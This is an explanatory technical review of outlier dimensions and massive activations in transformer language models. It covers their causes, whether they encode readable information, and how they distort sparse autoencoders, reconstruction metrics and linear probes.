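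An attention gate removes the need for attention sinks, but outlier dimensions persist in models that have one, such as Qwen3-Next, so that need can't be their cause. Only a gate placed after RMSNorm reduced them.

The third change in the table keeps a strong sink, with a sink ratio of 42.0%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations arise mainly to influence queries and keys. The values are probably also small because the block outputs pass through normalisation too, which limits how much any one block can add to the residual stream.

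The measure used by He and colleagues can't distinguish dimensions that are large everywhere from those that are large at only a few tokens, because it takes each dimension's root mean square over all inputs. A value of 2,622 at one token in 512 would be enough to raise the root mean square to at least 116. Since the standard models in these experiments probably had both kinds of outlier, the large reductions with SOAP suggest that it affects both, but don't prove it.

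How well an architectural fix works can also depend on the rest of the training setup. In He and colleagues' tests, an earlier form of gated attention had a kurtosis of 4.5 with its original settings, but 28.8 without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training.

Jungwoo Park and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the optimiser account. According to McClendon and colleagues, Park's team replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring single coordinates, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual activation outliers. Many of the experiments above used a few billion tokens, so this result makes it much less likely that outliers would appear later in a longer run. It is also strong evidence that language models don't need outliers in individual coordinates, at least at that size.

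### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these accounts explain different parts of the effect and can be true together. Attention heads benefit from an attention sink, and in a normalised model a very long vector is an easy way to make one. The vector's length protects the sink from large gradients. Adam concentrates this length in a few coordinates, the feed-forward block produces it in the trained model, and weight decay eventually stops its growth.

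The attention and gradient accounts can both be true, even though massive activations create sinks in the first and sinks create massive activations in the second, because training takes many steps. A weak sink could lead to gradients that favour a longer vector, which could then strengthen the sink. The experiments with V-scale and gated attention are consistent with this loop, but nobody has yet shown the two effects strengthening each other step by step in one training run.

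The frequency account, at least in its strong form, is harder to reconcile with the other explanations. Skewed word frequencies can't be enough to cause outliers if training on the same text with a different optimiser largely prevents them. Outlier dimensions are also less well explained than massive activations, because most of the work on gradients, feed-forward blocks and weight decay concerns only the sink token.

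No account yet predicts which dimensions will grow large. McClendon and colleagues compared the dimensions that stayed large in Pythia-410m with those that later collapsed, and found that Adam's rescaled gradients supported both groups about equally. Mao and colleagues likewise can't explain why training makes dimension 894, rather than another, the trigger in Llama-3.2-1B.

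## Do outlier dimensions carry readable information?

Researchers differ on how much the value of an outlier dimension reveals about the text. Some have found that outlier dimensions hold general statistics of language, such as which words are common. Others have found that they hold knowledge of a task or subject. A third group places most of the content outside the dominant dimensions or directions.

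### A constant preference for common words

Macocco and colleagues had eight models predict the next token for 50,000 100-word passages from Wikipedia. In one run, they set all the last-layer outliers (dimensions with an extreme median value) to zero. In another, they kept only the outliers and set all other dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with only outliers | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens without outliers |
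|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
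| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points, while removing the same number of random dimensions never lowered it by more than 0.1. Removing the outliers also made the predictions more varied. With only its outliers left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Predicting such common words gives low accuracy but is sometimes correct, since "the" and "a" are the right answer 7.5% of the time.

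The preference comes from the unembedding matrix, which holds each token's output weights w. With h as the final vector, the score of a token t splits into two sums:

score of t = Σ (outliers) hⱼ · wₜⱼ + Σ (other dimensions) hⱼ · wₜⱼ

In many outlier dimensions, the weights correlate with how common a token is. A large, steady value of hⱼ therefore raises the scores of common tokens. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to a token whose score they don't change. When the model predicts "the", the other 5,084 dimensions together add only about the same amount.

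Macocco and colleagues looked at passages where Pythia-12B predicted a rare word, "States", to see whether the outliers lower the score of "the" when it doesn't fit. The outliers still added about 5 to the score of "the" and only a modest amount to that of "States", but the other dimensions favoured "States" strongly enough to overcome the difference. The outliers act as a nearly constant bias, and the rest of the vector adapts the prediction to the context.

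On this account, the outliers' contribution reflects English in general and carries little information about the specific passage. Their values aren't perfectly constant, though. Some correlate with the frequency of the token the model predicts, so an observer might be able to tell whether a common word is coming. Replacing the outliers with their averages, instead of zero, would show how much this variation matters.

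The account holds for five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions roughly cancel, and removing the outliers has little effect. StableLM-12B loses 19 points without its outliers, but its predictions become far less varied rather than more varied. BERT is another exception because disabling its outliers made it predict common words too often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that BERT's different design and the different selection rule may explain this.

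A model also doesn't need outliers to favour common words. At step 500 of its training, Pythia-12B had a single outlier dimension and already predicted words like "the" and "and" too often. By step 4,000 it had 38, but removing them lowered its score by only 0.4 points. By step 16,000, removing the 22 it then had lowered its score by 3.3 points. Training seems to have moved an existing bias toward common words into these dimensions.

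### One dimension in place of a classifier

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether a single outlier dimension could replace the whole vector. They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive (SST-2) or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). They counted a dimension as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average, and tested the one with the highest variance.

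The classifier was a simple cut-off. The group computed the dimension's mean over 500 training sentences and tried cut-offs from 50 below the mean to 50 above it, in steps of 0.5. They kept the cut-off and the direction that worked best on the training data, then applied them to validation data. The table gives accuracies averaged over four random seeds.

| Model | All five tasks, full model | All five tasks, one dimension | QNLI, full model | QNLI, one dimension |
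|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 80.1% | 62.9% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 90.1% | 69.7% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 92.8% | 59.7% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 86.5% | 66.1% |

GPT-2 is the clearest success. On SST-2, its single dimension scored within 0.1 points of the full model. Rudman and colleagues report each loss as a percentage of the full model's score, which makes some failures look mild. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Pythia-160M fell from 61.8% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, but they list this as a 19% decrease.

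The highest-variance dimension does not always predict the label best. On QNLI, BERT's highest-variance dimension alone scored 22.7% below the full model, whereas its fifth-largest outlier alone scored only 0.6% below. In tests of every dimension separately, many predicted the label well, and accuracy generally rose with variance.

That correlation needs careful interpretation, because separating the two classes itself creates variance. If a dimension averages +3 for one class and −3 for the other, with a variance of 1 inside each class, its total variance is 10. So a dimension can become an outlier because fine-tuning has made it encode the label.

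This can't be the full explanation for GPT-2, whose three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised their variance and lowered their average, as one would expect if it turned fairly steady values into values that depend on the label. A dimension with large values suits this because a small weight on it changes the classifier's output more than the same weight on a dimension with small values. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can make an outlier dimension carry information about the task. It is much weaker evidence that the dimension carried such information beforehand, because Rudman and colleagues applied the cut-off after fine-tuning.

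### Dimensions that respond to a subject

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, tested released chat models without fine-tuning them. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and professional subjects, with 50 questions per subject to find important dimensions and another 50 for evaluation. They first set each dimension to zero, one at a time, in every layer after the embedding. Zeroing the most harmful dimension for each subject lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 points in Gemma-2-2B and 51.3 points in Qwen3-8B, which left Qwen3-8B at 22.0%, below chance.

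The effects shrink quickly, and the smaller ones are hard to trust. The tenth most harmful dimension in Gemma-2-2B lowered the score by 4.1 points, or about two questions out of 50. With 2,304 dimensions to try on the same questions, some would appear to have an effect that large by chance.

Testing every dimension is slow, so the group looked for a shortcut. They gave each dimension a score based only on its size:

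sⱼ = average over layers and questions of |average of hⱼ over the question's tokens|

The 100 highest-scoring dimensions in Gemma-2-2B included 89% of the ten most harmful ones, compared with about 4% for a random choice of 100. Large dimensions clearly influence this model, but a dimension that is necessary for every subject doesn't help identify which subject a question belongs to.

Zeroing the fifth-ranked dimension for a subject lowered scores on that subject by 3.4 points on average, while zeroing the fifth-ranked dimension for a different subject lowered them by 1.9. More than half of the drop was therefore general, but some of it seems to depend on the subject.

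#### What the values respond to

The group also looked at which tokens had the highest values in each dimension. In biology questions, dimension 2106 was highest at tokens such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and biological terms made up 73% of its top 100 tokens. Its variance was 80.5 in biology questions, compared with 33.5 in maths questions. Dimension 1046 tended to be highest at numbers and variables in maths questions, but did not show this pattern in biology questions.

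Dimension 334 is the largest and ranks first in both subjects. Roh and colleagues describe it as a marker of the topic, because the tokens where it is highest include "mathematics" in one set and "biology" in the other. In one question about fats, it was 148 at "lipids" and 147 at "biology", but also 121 at "the" and 116 at a question mark. Most of the value is a constant level of over 100, and the topic adds fairly little to it. At the beginning-of-sequence token it was about 2,044, so this dimension also has a massive activation.

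Dimension 2106 provides better evidence and is much less extreme than dimension 334. In biology, dimension 334 has an average magnitude of 115, while dimension 2106 ranks seventh, with a magnitude between 11 and 17. That is still about ten times the magnitude of the average dimension. Subject matter seems easier to read from moderately large dimensions than from the most extreme one.

#### Adjusting only the large dimensions

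Roh and colleagues then tested whether the selected dimensions could improve the model's answers. For each subject, they took the average hidden state on questions Gemma-2-2B had answered correctly and subtracted the average hidden state on questions it had answered incorrectly. They added a multiple of this difference to the hidden states on new questions, either in all dimensions or only in the selected ones.

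Accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 points with the selected dimensions and 1.5 with all of them. The selected dimensions did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and the same in 18.

This result only weakly supports the claim that the selected dimensions hold subject knowledge. The average gain of 3.1 points is about one and a half questions per subject, and the group reported each method's best result over all settings. Restricting the change to selected dimensions probably adds another setting to tune, the number of dimensions, which gives that method another chance of a lucky result. The comparison also doesn't include a run with equally large dimensions chosen for a different subject.

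### Predicting from signs alone

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla replaced each positive value in the final hidden state with 1 and each negative value with −1, which gives every dimension the same size. This should ruin the model's prediction if that prediction depends mainly on how large the outliers are. The table shows how often the right token stayed in the model's top five across 200 prompts. The unchanged vectors score 100%, so the right token appears to be the model's original prediction.

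| Model | Signs of all dimensions | Signs of the 800 largest only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 72.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.0% | 96.5% |

Shuffling the signs among the dimensions reduced the score to 0%. A later version of the work, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), reports a range of 56% to 94% for the same test. The signs are less reliable for identifying the exact token, which stayed in first place for only 38% to 63% of prompts in the earlier version.

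How drastic this replacement is depends on the vector. The cosine similarity between a vector and its own signs is:

cosine = Σ|hⱼ| / (√d · ‖h‖)

The cosine similarity between a Gaussian vector and its vector of signs is about 0.80, so the signs preserve most of the direction. It is only about 0.13 for the earlier XLNet example, where one dimension holds 98.6% of the squared magnitude. Either the final vectors in these newer models are less lopsided than XLNet's, or the size of their outliers matters little for choosing the token. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the accuracy figures.

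The last column of the table is evidence against the view, sometimes drawn from this result, that the content lies in the quiet dimensions. Keeping only the 800 largest dimensions improved the score in every model, and Nalagatla concludes that the quiet ones act as noise. But 800 dimensions are between 16% and 31% of the total, far more than the handful that usually count as outliers, so the information needed for prediction seems to be spread over hundreds of medium and large dimensions.

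Outlier dimensions may contribute particularly little to a method based on signs. The sign of a dimension that is positive on half of all tokens provides 1 bit of information, while the sign of one that is positive on 99% of them provides about 0.08 bits. When Nalagatla grouped tokens by how many signs they share, dimensions that nearly always had the same sign dominated the comparison until he subtracted each dimension's mean.

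When Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the sign of one dimension while a model was running, the scores it gave to a concept's words did not change. The scores fell only when they flipped the signs of more than about 200 to 500 of the concept's dimensions together.

### Do concepts avoid the dominant directions?

A concept can also lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied 27 such directions in 17 models. The concepts were simple contrasts between words, such as male and female, a country and its capital, or a verb and its past tense. For each concept, they took pairs of words, fed each word to the model by itself, and averaged the differences between the final-layer vectors across pairs.

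They then ranked directions by their share of the unembedding matrix's total squared length and measured how each concept vector spreads over this ranking. A random vector reaches half of its squared length once the ranked directions cover 76% of the matrix's total. The concept vectors reached half only at 93%, on average, so they lay mostly along the weaker directions. But Llama-3.2-3B showed no difference, and OLMoE showed the reverse, with 62% for concepts and 74% for random vectors.

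The method itself could produce this result, because subtracting one paired word from the other cancels what they share, which may include the dominant directions. The group therefore repeated the analysis with the weights of trained classifiers, which involve no subtraction. They used a summary score that is lower when a vector avoids the dominant directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the score was −0.272 for the word differences, −0.185 for the classifiers and −0.175 for a random vector, so the classifiers give little support in this model. Sparse autoencoder features gave clearer support in Gemma-2-2B, where nearly all scored below the random range.

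Acharya and colleagues propose that the dominant directions encode grammar and the weaker ones encode meaning. In six of eight models, a part-of-speech classifier was more accurate with the top 10% of directions than with the bottom 10%, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 points. In the other two, both Qwen2.5 models, the bottom 10% gave better accuracy. Accuracy with all directions was 78% to 86%, far above either subset, so grammatical information is also spread widely.

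The main limitation for outlier dimensions is that these directions come from the unembedding matrix, not the activations. A dimension can have huge activations but tiny weights in the matrix, and it would then rank as weak. The finding therefore doesn't show that concepts avoid outlier dimensions. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that directions computed from activations might show a different pattern.

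### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group chose to measure.

| Study | Models | Where it looked | What it singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macocco and colleagues | Eight models, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Last layer | Dimensions with an extreme median value |
| Rudman and colleagues | Eight small models after fine-tuning | Sentence vectors | Dimensions with at least five times the average variance |
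| Roh and colleagues | Mainly Gemma-2-2B | Average over all layers | The 100 dimensions with the largest average size |
| Nalagatla | Four models, 4 to 32 billion parameters | Final hidden state | Signs of all dimensions or the 800 largest |
| Acharya and colleagues | 17 models, up to 14 billion parameters | Final layer | Dominant directions of the unembedding matrix |

The rule used to select outlier dimensions can almost determine whether they appear to carry readable information. Macocco's rule selects dimensions with extreme medians, so it would include one that equals 180 on every token. Rudman's rule selects for high variance, so it would exclude that dimension but include one that swings widely around zero, which Macocco's could miss. It isn't surprising, then, that Macocco's rule turned up something like a constant, while Rudman's turned up dimensions that differ between inputs.

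A dimension can predict a label even when most of the information about that label is in other dimensions. Suppose an outlier's average differs between two classes by two standard deviations, while 100 independent, non-outlier dimensions each differ by only 0.6. The best cut-off on the outlier gives 84% accuracy. Each of the other dimensions gives 62% alone, but together they give 99.9%. A classifier using all of them would lose almost no accuracy if the outlier were removed, even though the outlier is the best single predictor.

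GPT-2's largest dimension can hold a film review's sentiment after fine-tuning even if hundreds of other dimensions hold it too, which makes the findings easier to reconcile. The results don't support a general claim that outliers are meaningless or that they are central to a model's knowledge.

### Controls for size and for information

Most of these studies compare outliers with random dimensions, which isn't a fair test of how much information each carries. Setting a dimension to zero moves the vector by that dimension's full value, so zeroing an outlier is a much bigger change. In *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that disabling four of the 1,024 dimensions in T5-11B, a model from Google, lowered its score by 14.7 points, while disabling four random non-outliers made no significant difference. In an instruction-tuned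 version, disabling 100 outliers lowered the score by 4.9 points, while disabling 512 ordinary dimensions lowered it by only 0.6. They disabled at least as many ordinary dimensions as outliers in each comparison, but didn't match the dimensions by magnitude.

One remedy is to choose random dimensions of about the same magnitude. This works when the outliers are only somewhat larger than the next-largest dimensions. It is impossible in XLNet's final layer, where zeroing dimension 667 moves the vector by 180, but zeroing all 767 others together would move it by only about 21. In such cases, the closest substitute is a random change of the same length, spread over many dimensions.

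Changing a hidden state's length can do more or less harm than changing its direction, depending on the ability tested. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved the hidden states of Pythia-410M by equal distances, changing either only their length or only their direction. With a small move, changing direction raised the loss about 40 times as much as changing length. With a larger move, changing length lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4 points, while changing direction lowered it by only 1.6. Vardhan and Teja changed whole vectors rather than single outlier dimensions, and found different patterns in models with RMSNorm.

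To test whether an outlier dimension carries information about a label, researchers can train one classifier on that dimension alone, one on all the other dimensions, and one on the full vector. If the classifier without the outlier scores as high as the one with the full vector, the outlier isn't the main carrier of that information. Running the same test before and after fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning put the information in the outlier dimension.

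Shuffled labels are also useful when a study searches many dimensions and reports the best one. Rudman and colleagues' method has 201 cut-offs and two directions for each dimension, or more than 300,000 possible rules across GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The best of these rules will fit even random labels better than chance on the training sentences. Choosing the dimension on one set of data and scoring it on another removes this advantage.

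## What do outliers do to the tools for reading model internals?

Most other tools for reading hidden representations, besides classifiers, also rely on lengths, variances or dot products, so a few large coordinates can affect them. The best-documented effects are on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a hidden representation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features.

For each input vector x, an SAE computes a score for every feature i:

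zᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

Here wᵢ holds the feature's weights, b is a bias vector that the SAE subtracts from every input, and cᵢ is the feature's own bias. A rule then sets most scores to zero. A common type, the TopK SAE, discards negative scores and keeps only the k largest of the rest, often 64 out of thousands. The SAE multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

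x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept they can recognise.

### Features that never activate

A dead feature has a score of zero on every input, so it contributes nothing. Its weights also receive no gradient, so it can't learn. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In the protein model ESM3, the rate ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

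The SAE settings were identical, so the difference had to come from the activations. Both biases start at zero, and the input can be split into its mean over all tokens, μ, and the rest:

zᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The term wᵢ · μ is the same for every token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension starts at about +10 on every token, and a feature with a weight of −0.01 starts at about −10. The part that depends on the token is typically about 1, so before training begins, the first feature is always on and the second is dead.

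In a TopK SAE, a feature with a positive score can also be dead. If the same 64 features have the largest wᵢ · μ, TopK selects them on almost every token and the others stay inactive.

#### Predicting how many features die

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by dividing the length of the vector of means by the length of the vector of standard deviations:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

An SAE usually starts with random weight vectors of length 1. In d dimensions, wᵢ · μ then varies between features with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, while wᵢ · (x − μ) varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Among 100,000 tokens, the largest value of the second term is typically about 4.26 standard deviations above zero. A feature is dead if even this value can't lift its score above zero. The number of dimensions cancels out, which leaves:

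share below zero on every token ≈ Φ(−4.26/γ)

share never among the top k ≈ Φ(t − 4.26/γ)

Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and t is the value that only a fraction k/n of the distribution exceeds, where n is the number of features. For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is about 2.42. The formulas then give these predictions for an untrained SAE:

| γ | Below zero on every token | Never among the top 64 |
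|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| Upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the features in the column before it. Simon and colleagues compared γ with actual death rates at the start of training in 454 combinations of model and layer. Although the formulas have no fitted parameters, the rank correlations were strong, at 0.82 for features stuck below zero and 0.89 for features that never reached the top k.

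The group applied LayerNorm to each token before measuring γ. Without this step, a few very long vectors can inflate the standard deviations and hide the problem. In the image model DINOv3-7B, γ measured without LayerNorm even correlated negatively with feature death (−0.61).

A low γ doesn't rule out massive activations. If a dimension is huge at one token in 4,096 and zero elsewhere, its mean is only about 1/64 of its standard deviation. The language models in the study were also fairly small (GPT-2, Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, and ModernBERT). Training without dead features was possible on all of them, but this is weak evidence about much larger chat models.

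#### Why training is slow to fix it

In principle, the SAE could learn to subtract the mean by moving b to μ. But its features learn to reproduce the mean much faster than b does, because the large input multiplies every small change in their weights. Once the features reproduce the mean, little error remains to move b further.

In experiments with artificial data, b moved about 99% of the way to μ within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. When γ was 30 or more, it moved only 50% to 70% of the way in 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of the features were still dead. AuxK, a common remedy for dead features, trains them to predict the SAE's reconstruction error. It gives no gradient to features with negative scores, so it helps at moderate γ but much less at high γ.

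A better remedy is to start b at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant term before training starts. Centring reduced initial feature death from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features also captured more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentred one with 8,192 features (73).

The arithmetic mean is sometimes a poor centre, because a few tokens with extreme values can pull it far from the other tokens' vectors. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. The choice between mean and median made little difference in 15 of 19 models. The table shows initial death rates for the other four, each at the layer where the choice mattered most.

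| Model | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In Evo1, a genome model, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so only features that align with those directions can enter the top k. Centring reduced the share of features that were initially dead from 96% to 73%, and whitening eliminated the rest. Qwen3-8B has nearly all its variance in two directions, so it might need whitening too.

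### One dimension in a birdsong model

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* shows how a single dimension can cause dead SAE features. When the group trained TopK SAEs on Bird-MAE, a transformer for birdsong, about 80% of the features were dead from the start.

The group plotted a histogram of all the values in 300,000 token vectors from layer 14 of 24. A separate cluster of very large values came entirely from dimension 296 of 1,024, which ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625. The other dimensions mostly stayed between −10 and 10. These ranges imply a γ of at least about 3 before any normalisation, even if dimension 296 varies as much as its range allows.

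Dimension 296 had an ordinary value when it entered the first block and a value of about 2,200 when it left. The attention output was normal, so the large value came from the feed-forward part, whose last weight matrix has unusually large weights for this dimension. Later LayerNorms multiply the dimension by a weight close to zero, so the rest of the model hardly uses it.

The group fixed the problem by recording activations after the LayerNorm that precedes each feed-forward block. This is simple and effective, but the SAE then describes the input to one block instead of the residual stream. If the goal is to study the residual stream, starting b at the geometric median would be worth trying first.

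OSU NLP Group found the outlier by comparing Bird-MAE with DINOv3, which they considered well behaved. But Simon and colleagues found some of the highest death rates in their study in other versions of DINOv3, so a model is a safe reference only if someone has checked the same version and layer.

### Preparing activations for an SAE

Published SAEs differ in how they handle large values. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. They divide all activations from a given layer and site by one fixed number. This makes layers easier to compare, but it doesn't change γ or any dimension's share of the magnitude. Their SAE biases start at zero.

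*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates and scales the vector to length 1. This keeps tokens with very long vectors from counting more than others, but a dimension that dominates a vector still dominates it afterwards. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died. With AuxK and better starting weights, only 7% died in the largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

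Stronger corrections treat dimensions or directions separately. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardises every dimension before training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) whitens activations from Gemma-2-2B and leaves out padding and the start-of-text marker.

#### Leaving out the first token

Many groups drop the first token because massive activations often occur there. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested how much this helps by measuring the share of total variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most.

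| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2, and in Llama when the text begins with the start marker. It barely helps in Pythia and Qwen, so other tokens in those models must also have very large values. It is therefore safer to choose which tokens to drop by the length of their vectors than by their position.

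Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, uses this approach, leaving out extremely long vectors during training. Its developers don't give the exact cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried several. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, removing 0.8% of tokens reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

An SAE trained this way can fail badly on the tokens excluded from its training. When Delisle and Tan included all tokens, the squared error outside the first component was 178 times the variance there, which is the error they would have got by predicting the average for every token. Anyone who runs such an SAE over a whole text should therefore ignore its features on the excluded tokens.

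### High reconstruction scores with large errors

The usual test of an SAE is how closely it reconstructs its input, and massive activations can make this test nearly meaningless. Take the first token of LLaMA2-7B from the earlier worked example, where two coordinates hold almost all of the squared magnitude. An SAE that copied those two exactly and replaced the other 4,094 with zero would leave a squared error of:

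164 / 9,268,257 ≈ 0.002%

The reconstruction looks almost perfect, although it has lost everything the ordinary coordinates encode.

Studies usually report the share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. If w is the first principal component's share of the variance, the score splits into two parts:

unexplained overall = w · (unexplained along the component) + (1 − w) · (unexplained elsewhere)

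Delisle and Tan found that SAEs reproduce the first component almost exactly. If that component accounts for a fraction w of the total variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the overall unexplained share. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B left 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the first component. For GPT-2, the figures were about 0.4% and 14%.

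The hidden error also occurs on ordinary tokens. When the researchers tested Qwen only on tokens whose activations had ordinary length, the SAE left 1.4% of the variance unexplained overall and 28% unexplained outside the first component. They call the variance outside the first component "content". The label fits well when massive activations produce that component, but it could be misleading in a model where a dominant direction also carries information about the text.

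The gap is smaller in many published SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the first component was typically about twice the overall error, and for the older Gemma Scope and Llama Scope the two were nearly equal. The ratio of the two errors also depends on whether they are measured on normalised activations. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, it was 1.03 on normalised activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

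Researchers can also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how well the model still predicts text. Some studies report the result on a scale where 0% is the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI's largest SAE scored 98.2% on this scale, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

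#### Important features that don't recur

Massive activations also affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They then retrained the SAEs from different random starting points and looked for matching features, defined as those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with only 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

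The reason is that an SAE can build the dominant direction in many equally good ways. It can use one feature that points exactly along it, or several that point partly along it and partly sideways, as long as the sideways parts cancel. For example, these two features add up to a vector along the first axis:

(0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0)

If a researcher removes one of the two features, the other's sideways part of 0.8 is no longer cancelled, and the reconstruction is wrong in a direction unrelated to the outlier. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each important feature. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the damage that removing the whole feature did, so the importance score mostly measured the broken cancellation.

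A penalty on score size discourages such combinations, because features that point partly sideways need larger scores to produce the same reconstruction. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed reconstruction error.

The main proposed remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back to the output. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then had a match. The error outside the first component fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. An alternative for an existing SAE is to leave out of the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with the first component is 0.01 or more. This excludes fewer than 4% of live features and works about as well for finding features that recur.

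Vector length can distort features even without a dominant direction. A feature's score is a dot product, so doubling the length of a token's vector roughly doubles every score. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares standard SAEs with SAEs that score features by cosine similarity. The standard features with no counterpart in the cosine version fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. The ratio was 4.7 for the cosine version. A feature that seems to respond to a kind of word may partly be responding to vector length.

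### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of coordinates. Most probes include a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, and this penalty favours dimensions with large variation. In ridge regression, if a dimension is uncorrelated with the others and has standard deviation s, the penalty multiplies its weight by:

s² / (s² + λ)

When the penalty strength λ is 1, a dimension with a standard deviation of 20 keeps 99.8% of its weight, while one with a standard deviation of 0.3 keeps only 8%. The probe can therefore rely on an outlier dimension even when hundreds of ordinary dimensions together predict the label better.

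Without a penalty, rescaling a dimension doesn't change the best possible probe, but it can change the probe that training finds. Gradient descent needs small steps to stay stable along the large dimension, so it learns very slowly along the small ones. Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. Standardising the dimensions first, as for cosine similarity, avoids both problems.

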